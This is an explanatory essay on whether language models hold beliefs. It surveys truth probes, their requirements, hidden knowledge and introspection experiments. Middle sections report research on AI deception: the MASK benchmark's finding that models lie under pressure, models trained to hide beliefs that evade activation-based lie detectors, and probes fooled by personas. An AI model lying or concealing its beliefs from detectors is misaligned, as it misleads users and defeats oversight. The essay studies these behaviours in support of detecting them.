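A model's *activations* are the numbers it keeps for each word and adjusts in a series of steps, called layers, as it processes a text. By the last layer, the numbers for the final word have to contain everything the model will use to choose the next word. So if the model distinguishes true statements from false ones when choosing what to write, the difference should show up somewhere in the activations.

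A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at one point in the network and uses them to predict something about the text, which it never sees. The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. A *linear* probe calculates

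p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers label some statements true or false, then adjust w and b until p is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. They test the result on new statements.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose training has produced w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −0.5.

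| Statement | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 1) | 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, 1) | −1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2.5 | 0.08 |

The score depends on how far the activations lie in the direction of w, so researchers talk about looking for a "truth direction".

Probes like this often do well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier from 2024 that separated clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of a small model, Llama-3-8B. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that between three and eight dimensions carried the useful information in the nine models they examined. Non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

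### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are a problem if we want to know what a model thinks about questions that people can't answer themselves. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took yes-or-no questions and gave the model two versions of each, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They then looked for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that add up to one. For each pair, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

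(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Suppose a probe gives the two versions 0.9 and 0.2.

1. The probabilities add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01.
2. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the second term is 0.2² = 0.04.
3. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for everything. The term gives such a probe a loss of 0.25 on every pair.

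The method doesn't test for truth specifically, so a probe can pass by tracking anything else that flips when a statement is negated. Suppose a model keeps track of what a flat-earther would say. A probe that picked this up might give "yes" 0.95 and "no" 0.05 for the question "Is the earth flat?" Its loss would be only 0.0025, even though it would be tracking the wrong thing. The loss also stays the same if we swap the two probabilities, so it can't distinguish truth from falsehood. Herrmann and Levinstein mention other candidates, such as what most Westerners believe, and note that Farquhar and colleagues make a similar argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

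Burns and colleagues removed one misleading feature, whether the text ends in "yes" or "no". But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge either.

In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann confirmed these worries in practice. When they rephrased sentences using negation, the method of Burns and colleagues gave unreliable results. They also tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but not on negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". Adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes whose training had included some other negated sentences.

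Later work suggests one reason for such failures. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions that are connected with truth. One is general, while the other reverses for negated sentences. In a simplified form:

| Statement | True? | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
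| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | +1 |

If the training data contain only sentences like the first two, a probe can use either direction equally well. If it uses the one that reverses, it will be wrong about all the negated sentences. Better training data can fix this problem, but many other properties may coincide with truth in the data and not elsewhere.

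### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation must meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What it demands | What it rules out | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | States that don't track truth and so can't explain the model's success | Compare the scores with settled facts |
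| Coherence | The scores fit together logically and survive rewording | Mere features of the wording | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Uniformity | The same representation works for different subjects | A separate trick for each subject | Train a probe on cities and test it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation in choosing its output | Information that is present but idle | Change the representation and see whether the output changes |

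Accuracy is not enough by itself, because researchers can measure it only on facts that nobody seriously disputes. In those cases, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that scientists accept. Researchers can test coherence even on questions that nobody can answer. For example, a coherent believer won't be confident both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) similarly tests whether a probe's classification of a statement fits the premises that the model has just read. But coherence is not enough either, since a flat-earther's false opinions might be coherent.

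Using accuracy to find beliefs is awkward because beliefs can be false. Suppose a model wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia. A probe that reads the model's beliefs correctly should give that claim a high score. But if the probe's training data includes the claim, it will be labelled "false", and training will push the probe towards a low score. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that true beliefs are only a starting point. They compare their approach to Davidson's principle of charity. Once we understand how a stranger expresses her simple, true beliefs, we can start to identify her mistakes.

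Uniformity seems to matter more for reading beliefs easily than for having them, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. If Moore and Botterill are right that people store faces, smells and routes in different formats, human beliefs might not meet a strict version of this requirement.

Representationalists care most about how a representation is used, but use is hard to test because what a believer does also depends on what she wants. An honest adviser and a swindler both benefit from having true beliefs, but they tell their clients different things. The simplest test avoids this problem by asking the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true, then altering its activations along the direction thought to represent truth. If the answer gets worse, the model was probably using that direction, though the test shows only how it answers one kind of question.

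### The requirements in practice

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four requirements on models that generate text one word at a time. They trained linear probes, with controls, on two kinds of activation: the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers for each word, and the output of single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They found:

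- **Accuracy:** large models were strongly sensitive to truth.
- **Coherence:** this was moderate across models. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose scores should match how often statements are true, and by testing probes across datasets.
- **Uniformity:** when the training data were diverse, the truth directions were consistent across subjects.
- **Use:** pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did.

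The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

This is a considerable improvement on the 2023 results. The main weakness is the moderate result for coherence. If a representation changes between "Paris is in France" and "it is false that Paris is not in France", it is hard to describe it as the model's view about Paris. The result for uniformity also depends on varied training data. To discover an unknown belief, researchers would need a direction that works on subjects that were not in the probe's training data.

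When Cho and colleagues pushed activations along the direction they had found, the error rate changed by 10.9 percentage points, while random directions had no effect. So the model seems to use this direction in producing its answers, although a change of that size suggests that much else affects them too.

Probes do much worse when a model plays a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag falsehoods that the persona accepts or would follow the persona's beliefs. Many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers under the same persona prompt. Perhaps the probes had partly learned to recognise prompts that tend to produce false answers. If so, a high score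 is weak evidence of what either the model or the character takes to be true.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports a similar problem in 13 models trained to hide what they believe. Cooney checked for the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and in how they handled new tasks. Detectors that use activations worked fairly well when a prompt led a model to lie, but much worse on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

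### Do models represent anything?

Even if no probe has yet identified a belief, models might have representations, which representationalists think beliefs are made of. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do have them, because they satisfy five conditions drawn from leading theories of representation. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any depiction of the board.

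1. **Information.** A representation has to carry information about what it represents. Probes could tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.
2. **Causal power.** It has to affect what the system does. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.
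3. **Reasoning.** It has to take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT could find permissible moves even on boards that no legal game could produce, and larger models combine separately stored facts to answer a question.
4. **Structure.** Representations have to be related to one another as the things they represent are, like the symbols on a map. After seeing examples that matched reds to numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could work out the codes for blues.
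5. **Selection.** It has to exist because it was useful. A toad's visual state may represent small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. In a similar way, training keeps the settings that help a model to predict text.

The second condition provides the strongest answer to sceptics. A powerful enough probe could in principle learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from a record of the moves in the activations. The model would then carry information about the board without representing it. Editing the activations makes this explanation much less plausible, because the edits change what the model does as well as what the probe predicts.

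Some information that probes can find doesn't pass this test. Suppose someone secretly switches between a fair coin and a biased one, and announces only whether each flip lands heads or tails. An ideal listener would revise the probability that the biased coin is in use after each flip. Researchers call such probabilities a "belief state", a technical term that doesn't imply belief in the ordinary sense. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover these belief states from ordinary language models, with controls to check that the activations held more than the probabilities for the next flip.

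*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also found such information, then replaced activations to test whether it had any effect. In the earliest layers, the probe did well, but replacing the activations did not change the model's predictions as expected. The probe's success was therefore not enough to show that the model used the information in those layers.

The selection condition is more debatable. Training rewards a model for predicting text, so someone could say that its internal states have the function of representing text rather than the world. Goldstein and Levinstein's point about the physics textbook is also a reply to this. But they admit that not all the evidence is favourable. For instance, Othello-GPT may depend partly on a collection of narrow rules of thumb, and even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of the five conditions to a degree.

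But one can represent an event without believing that it happened, as a novelist does when describing an imaginary flood. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a believer might have to mark some of its representations as true and use those marks to decide what to say. They don't think the evidence settles whether models do this. Still, they expect representationalists to find this out more easily than interpretationists, because a model's behaviour is limited but its internal states are completely open to inspection.

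### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede doubt that open access to a model's internal states is such an advantage. They worry that researchers tend to find the concepts they bring with them. In Othello-GPT, for example, probes give very different results if researchers classify the pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. They worry most that probes can't distinguish belief from what Michael Bratman calls *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for some practical purpose.

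An electrician who thinks that a wire is probably dead will still treat it as live before she touches it. She accepts that the wire is live, but she doesn't believe it. Friedman and Duede's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances can change with what is at stake.
2. So to find out whether a state is a belief or an acceptance, we have to see how it varies as the evidence and the stakes change.
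3. Existing probes separate true statements from false ones, but they don't reveal this pattern of variation.
4. Therefore, existing probes can't show that a model believes something rather than merely accepting it.

This is a good objection to treating Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements as sufficient for belief. What someone accepts may be mostly accurate, fairly coherent and spread over many subjects, and it guides what she does. But the argument doesn't show that no probe could help distinguish belief from acceptance. Researchers could give a model the same evidence about a wire, ask it either whether to touch the wire or whether to bet a penny that the wire is live, and run the same probe in both cases. A score for "the wire is live" of 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second would look like acceptance. If the score stayed at 0.2 while the model still advised caution, that would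 look more like belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. This may explain why current probes fall short, but it isn't a reason to think the task is impossible.

They think research on internal states can be useful, but that it needs to start from careful observation of behaviour in varied settings. They support this with an example from neuroscience. Certain fish sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but observing the fish catch prey showed that prey produce much more localised signals. When the researchers used localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

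Friedman and Duede also argue that behaviour alone can answer many practical questions. Jiayi Geng and colleagues, for instance, asked models for their opinions on topics such as banning single-use plastics, and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models read about or debated the topic, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. This matters to people who deploy models, whether or not the models have beliefs.

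But we can't tell from this experiment whether the models changed their minds or merely went along with what they had read. This is a version of the distinction between belief and acceptance. The same problem arises in the experiments of Sutradhar and Roger, who rewarded a model for acting on a claim without mentioning that the claim came from its prompt. Evidence from inside the model could help us distinguish the two. We seem to need behaviour to decide what to look for there, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is enough to recognise belief.

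### When stored information would be a belief

Suppose researchers probe a model for the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F and find a representation that seems to mark the claim as true. A representationalist should want evidence of several further things before calling this representation a belief.

- **It is right about mistakes.** The score should be high in a model that has come to accept the false claim, and low in one that hasn't. A probe that always gives the claim a low score because 450°F is wrong is detecting truth, not belief.
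- **It has consequences.** Reversing the representation should change more than the answer to "Is this true?" It should also change the software that the model writes for an oven and its estimate of how soon the oven will wear out. Ned Block's conversation machine fails this test.
- **It responds to evidence.** A reliable cookbook should lower the score. Raising the cost of a ruined cake should not, even if it makes the model more careful.
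- **It works with different goals.** If we ask the model to mislead a rival baker, the score should stay high while the model recommends some other temperature.

The last two conditions help distinguish belief from acceptance and from role-play. If asking the model to play an incompetent cook changed the score, the representation might belong to the character, or it might only encode what the model is about to say.

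Demanding perfect results on every condition would be too strict, since people also ignore evidence and overlook obvious consequences. But a state must still meet the second condition to some degree to count as a belief. A state that affected only a model's answers to true-or-false questions would be like a rule of grammar, which guides speech but can't combine with most of what a speaker knows.

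A representationalist already has some reason to say that large models have something close to belief about simple, settled facts, such as that Paris is in France. Probes can recover from a model's activations whether such statements are true, and altering the activations changes what the model does. The case is much weaker for disputed questions and for things a model says in character, where existing probes are unreliable or hard to check and it is often unclear what score a probe should give.

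## What if a model's statements do not match its internal states?

A model can give one answer while a probe of its activations indicates another. It is then unclear which of the two, if either, the model believes.

### Right answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that models store but don't state. They gave three models, with seven to nine billion weights each, roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to produce the answer, or to say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another score came from a linear probe trained on other questions.

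They compared the scores by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and counting how often the correct one scored higher. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
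| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Across all questions, the probe's average was 40% higher than the best other scoring method's, though the gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

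Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, but by "knowledge" they mean only ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which is much less than knowing in the ordinary sense. The probe's top-ranked answer, "Volvo Buses", scores only 0.465, which means that it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right by the probe's own estimate. When the list always included a correct answer, the top-ranked answer was correct on only 32% of the questions. The researchers also did not test whether the models used the hidden answers in related tasks.

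Some mismatches have a simpler explanation, such as a bias toward one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, though the conclusion followed in only half of them. Yet when a probe of the model's internal states was given one valid and one invalid argument, it scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time.

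The model picks its answer by comparing a score for "yes" with a score for "no". If "yes" typically leads by seven points when an argument's conclusion follows and by five when it doesn't, the model will say "yes" in both cases, even though the size of the lead distinguishes them. Villuri and colleagues found this pattern. About 89% of the time, the lead was larger for an argument whose conclusion followed than for one whose conclusion didn't. Requiring a bigger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples helped about as much. So most of the information had reached the model's final scores, but a strong bias towards "yes" kept it from affecting the answers. In a model with eight billion weights, the probe was hardly better than the lead.

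A bias of this kind can't fully explain the Volvo case. If it raised the chance of calling an answer true by the same amount for every answer, the ranking of the answers wouldn't change, but the probe ranked them better than the model's outputs did. Such a bias is still a good reason to check a model's output scores before concluding that the model has hidden knowledge.

A probe may also detect something about the question rather than about the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly. Overall, probes that used a different model's activations did about as well as probes that used its own, perhaps because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Among questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes that used the model's own activations did about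 5% better on factual questions but no better on mathematical ones.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) provides better evidence that some probes depend on what a model has stored. Dingeto borrowed a forensic technique in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gave eight models questions with candidate answers and used their activations to identify which answer each model seemed to recognise. The method was 70% to 87% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy stayed high when a model concealed an answer that it otherwise gave. When further training had removed the knowledge, accuracy fell to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

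### When a mismatch is a lie

A model may also answer a question one way when nothing is at stake, and another way when it is under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used this to measure lying in 30 models, with 1,500 examples. Suppose the fact in question is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test then works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model about the rate three times in a neutral way. (For yes-or-no matters, they add two indirect questions.) If its answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
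2. They give it a prompt that creates a reason to say something else, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for a politician who would benefit from a lower figure.
3. Another model works out what figure each answer implies. If the figure in the press statement contradicts the belief, this counts as a lie. Evasive answers don't count, and neither do cases in which the neutral answers were inconsistent.

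Ten well-known models lied at rates ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. All ten date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Larger models were more accurate when asked neutrally, but they were not more honest.

Calling the press statement a lie assumes that the model has a belief. On the usual definition, lying means saying something you believe is false and intending others to accept it. Someone who misreads a timetable and says the last train has gone is wrong, but she isn't lying. Conflicting statements aren't enough to make someone a liar either, since an actor can give one age on stage and another at the stage door without lying to anyone. Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs could not lie in this sense.

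They directly observe a conflict between two answers. To call this a lie, they assume that consistent neutral answers express a belief. They also design the examples so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but they don't test separately for an intention to mislead. A dispositionalist may find the assumption about belief reasonable as a start, since believers tend to repeat what they believe when they have no reason not to. But the model could also be accepting the neutral answer in order to act as a helpful assistant, just as it accepts the press statement in order to act as a press officer.

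Hidden knowledge is another problem for this test. If asked about the Volvo B58 in this way, the model would probably say "BMW" each time, and the test would treat this as its belief. If a pressure prompt then led it to say "Volvo", the test would count a true statement as a lie. That could be correct, since people sometimes say something true while trying to deceive. But a representationalist who took the probe's ranking seriously might suspect that the neutral answer, "BMW", failed to express what the model had stored.

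Ren and colleagues also checked their results with one of the models, GPT-4o. After it had answered under pressure, they removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with their classification in 83.6% of cases. This is some support for the classification, but the model could have given these replies without any access to its earlier internal states. Its previous answer was still in the conversation, so it could read that answer and judge whether it was false, as any other reader could.

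### Can a model detect its own states?

A self-report could settle what a model believes only if it drew on something that a reader of the conversation can't see. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports 2025 experiments in which Anthropic tested whether its models' self-reports could do this.

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about oceans", and subtracted its average activations after requests about other things. What remained represented the concept of an ocean.
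2. He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, and on some trials he added the ocean pattern to its activations.
3. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the concept's word and named the concept correctly. Had it used the word first, it might have inferred the injection from its own writing, for example by noticing that it was writing about oceans. With 50 concepts and the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

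In one of the failures, the model denied detecting any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Its answer is a little like the loud denials of Tim, the anxious husband, because in both cases something the speaker denies seems to be affecting the speaker's behavior.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large models that anyone can download. One of them, Qwen, reported an injected thought in up to 54% of usable trials, depending on where in the network they made the injection, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time. They conclude that the models can detect *that* something is unusual, but not *what* it is. Similarly, a driver may hear that her car sounds odd and guess that the brakes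 are the problem because that is what people usually say. Lederman and Mahowald think that when a model does name the right concept, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

Even the evidence that Qwen detects injected thoughts is not entirely secure. At one setting, Qwen also answered 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the whole result.

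Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reach a more negative conclusion. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on just those trials in which someone has injected a concept, so a model that can only tell that something is unusual will pass. They therefore added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials as well, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. (Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used.)

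In some experiments, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A re-examination found that simple classifiers that saw only the input's words did at least as well. The models could therefore have succeeded by using patterns in the text, without detecting anything about themselves.

Other results are mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes. In one experiment it describes, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model trained on records of that behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether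 they had produced a text with a high or low randomness setting, and their answers were no better than chance.

So it would be unwise to settle what a model believes just by asking it. An injected concept should also be easy to notice, because it is large, sudden and artificial. If models usually miss it, we have little reason to expect them to report reliably on a faint preference for "Volvo Buses" over "BMW".

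### What a model can put into words

Even if models report their states unreliably, some states may be much more available for report than others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these more available states. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they estimated which pattern, when added to the model's activations, would make the model more likely to say that word immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Usually only a couple of dozen of these patterns are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations made up of these patterns the "J-space".

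They then tested whether these patterns affect what the model reports. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

To test whether the J-space was special, they split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. They repeated the replacement with each part, scaled to the same size, and checked how often the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers.

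| What they replaced | New concept among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The word patterns themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

The part of a concept outside the J-space, about 93% of it, had a small effect, which disappeared when the researchers also prevented that part from re-entering the J-space at a later step. They had chosen the word patterns for their effect on what the model says, so the patterns were bound to have some connection with its reports. But that choice did not ensure that the rest of the concept would have almost no effect.

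This is good evidence that internal states can determine what a model reports, but weaker evidence that the model notices those states. When Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the injected-thought experiment, they wrote the start of the model's reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, and the model only had to say what the thought was. It might have named whatever concept was most active, as someone asked to say a word might say the one on her mind.

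The J-space is also a poor candidate for a belief box. According to a summary by Anthropic, a model that can't use its J-space still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts, though it can no longer do complex reasoning. So it seems able to recall that Paris is in France, for example, without using the J-space. In another experiment, a model read a passage set in the past. When the researchers asked it to predict the next word, it took the tense into account, but the word "past" did not appear in its J-space. The word did appear there when they asked when the events took place.

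The J-space is more like what a person has in mind at the moment than everything she believes. A model could therefore have a belief whose content is absent from its J-space until a question requires it, so failing to find that content there would not show that the model lacks the belief.

### Reports with the wrong cause

Models learn to talk about themselves from text where people say things like "I'm not sure" and "I'm only guessing". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model says it is uncertain, it may only be repeating what people say in similar situations. Such a report can still be true. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of network most language models use, because it learned to say so in training and not because it inspected itself.

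A model's report about its internal state can be accurate without being caused by that state, so checking its accuracy is not enough. Suppose that obscure questions put a model into an unsettled state, with no answer clearly ahead, and that the model has picked up people's habit of saying "I'm guessing" when they answer such questions. It will then say "I'm guessing" exactly when its state is unsettled. But it says so because the question is obscure, and would say the same if its state were different. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*.

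To rule out causal bypass, in which a model's report comes from the question rather than from its internal state, researchers have to change the state and keep the question the same. If a model says it is guessing, for example, they can make one answer much stronger inside the network. If the model then stops saying it is guessing, its report depended at least partly on the state. If it still says so, the report probably came from the wording of the question. Tang and colleagues trained models to report simple internal signals, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron, and found that ordinary training led to causal bypass. They propose training models on signals that researchers have altered, so that a model can report correctly only by tracking the signal itself.

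A model's report may also depend on the same internal cause as the behaviour it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to have new preferences, then asked them about those preferences in a separate conversation. The models acted on the preferences long before they could describe them faithfully. Once they could, their descriptions and their behaviour seemed to share a cause in one part of the network.

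A report can still have value even though its words come from other people. Kate, who panicked in her history exam, learned the word "guess" from others, as everyone does, but when she says that she is guessing, she says it because her mind has gone blank.

### The date of a bridge

Here is a case like Kate's. Someone asks a model when the bridge in a small town opened. It answers, "1874, but I'm only guessing." The bridge opened in 1871. Researchers run a probe that has done well on other questions of this kind. It scores ten candidate years, and 1871 gets clearly the highest score. Does the model believe that the bridge opened in 1871?

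The table shows what follows from several views that philosophers have applied to people. According to the masked-disposition reply, Kate believes the date because she still has the disposition and her panic only keeps it from showing. On the capacity-tendency account, knowing is being able to get something right, and believing is tending to act on it. The subdoxastic test is whether information is available to report and can combine with other information, which is not true of a rule of grammar.

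| View | Verdict on the case so far | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-disposition reply | It believes this only if something is blocking a disposition to accept 1871 | Removing an obstacle, without supplying the date, makes it answer "1871" |
| Capacity-tendency account | It doesn't believe this, and it is doubtful that it knows it | It often gives the right year when someone words the question differently |
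| Representationalism | Unclear, because nobody has shown what the information does | Altering the information changes its answers to related questions |
| Dispositionalism | It doesn't believe this | It relies on 1871 in other tasks, which might make it an in-between case |
| Interpretationism | It doesn't believe this, and is best described as unsure | Its other answers make more sense if it takes 1871 to be the year |
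| Subdoxastic test | The information fails on access, and may fail on integration | The information combines freely with other things it has stored |

Most of these verdicts depend on whether the model can use the information. The researchers could ask, for example, whether people could cross the bridge in 1872. If the model had only the 1874 date, it should answer no. If it answers yes, and also gives the right answers about other dates between 1871 and 1874, it seems to be relying on the earlier year. If weakening the signal for 1871 then reverses those answers, a representationalist would have some reason to say that the signal is a belief or part of one. But the model would still answer "1874" when asked directly, so a dispositionalist should probably call this an in-between case at most.

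The model's remark that it is only guessing helps very little. If the remark merely follows human habit, we learn nothing from it about what the model has stored. If an unsettled internal state caused it, we learn that the model was not confident of 1874, which is compatible with every verdict in the table. The model's answer conflicts with the probe, but that doesn't make it a lie by the standard of the MASK test, which treats what a model says when asked neutrally as its belief. This model has given no other answer.

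### How the model differs from Kate

The most obvious difference is that Kate wrote down the right year, which is evidence that the information was still in her memory and guided what she did. The model got the year wrong, and the only sign of the right one is a score that someone else computed.

We also know from her story that Kate had learned the date. We may have no record of whether the model's training text included the year the bridge opened, or whether the model retained it. The probe might have favoured 1871 for a poor reason, for instance because many similar bridges opened around then. Researchers could get closer to Kate's case by training a model on documents that give the date, as Slocum and colleagues did with false claims. They could then check that the model can state the date before looking for a prompt that prevents it from doing so.

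The story of the bridge also includes nothing like Kate's panic, which soon passes, allowing her to recall the date. For all we know, the model answers "1874" under the best conditions it will ever have.

Some other models do seem to have something like a mask that keeps internal information out of their answers. The clearest case is the small model that answered "yes" to every argument. Four worked examples, which did not contain the answers, reduced its bias, and it then answered about 82% of the same questions correctly. Detecting injected thoughts may be similar. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the middle of the network often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than it did without an injection, but this preference faded in the last layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a result in which suppressing a model's tendency to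 refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. In these cases we can name an obstacle, or at least see where the signal fades, but Gekhman and colleagues did not identify an obstacle for the answers that their models never gave.

Finally, the probe may supply an ability that the model lacks. A tree's rings carry information about its age, and a forester knows how to read them, but the tree does not know how old it is. Likewise, a probe may learn to combine the model's activations in a way that no later part of the network does. In that case the model carries information about the bridge but cannot use it, whereas Kate could write "1603" without such help.

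This makes the model a poor counterexample to the thesis that knowing requires believing. In Gekhman and colleagues' sense of "know", the model may well know that the bridge opened in 1871 without believing it, but their definition involves only rankings, so the thesis does not concern that kind of knowledge. In the ordinary sense, the main reason to doubt that the model believes the date is that it may be unable to use the information, which is equally a reason to doubt that it knows the date. In Kate's case, we could grant that she knew the date before deciding whether she believed it, because she had studied it and got it right.
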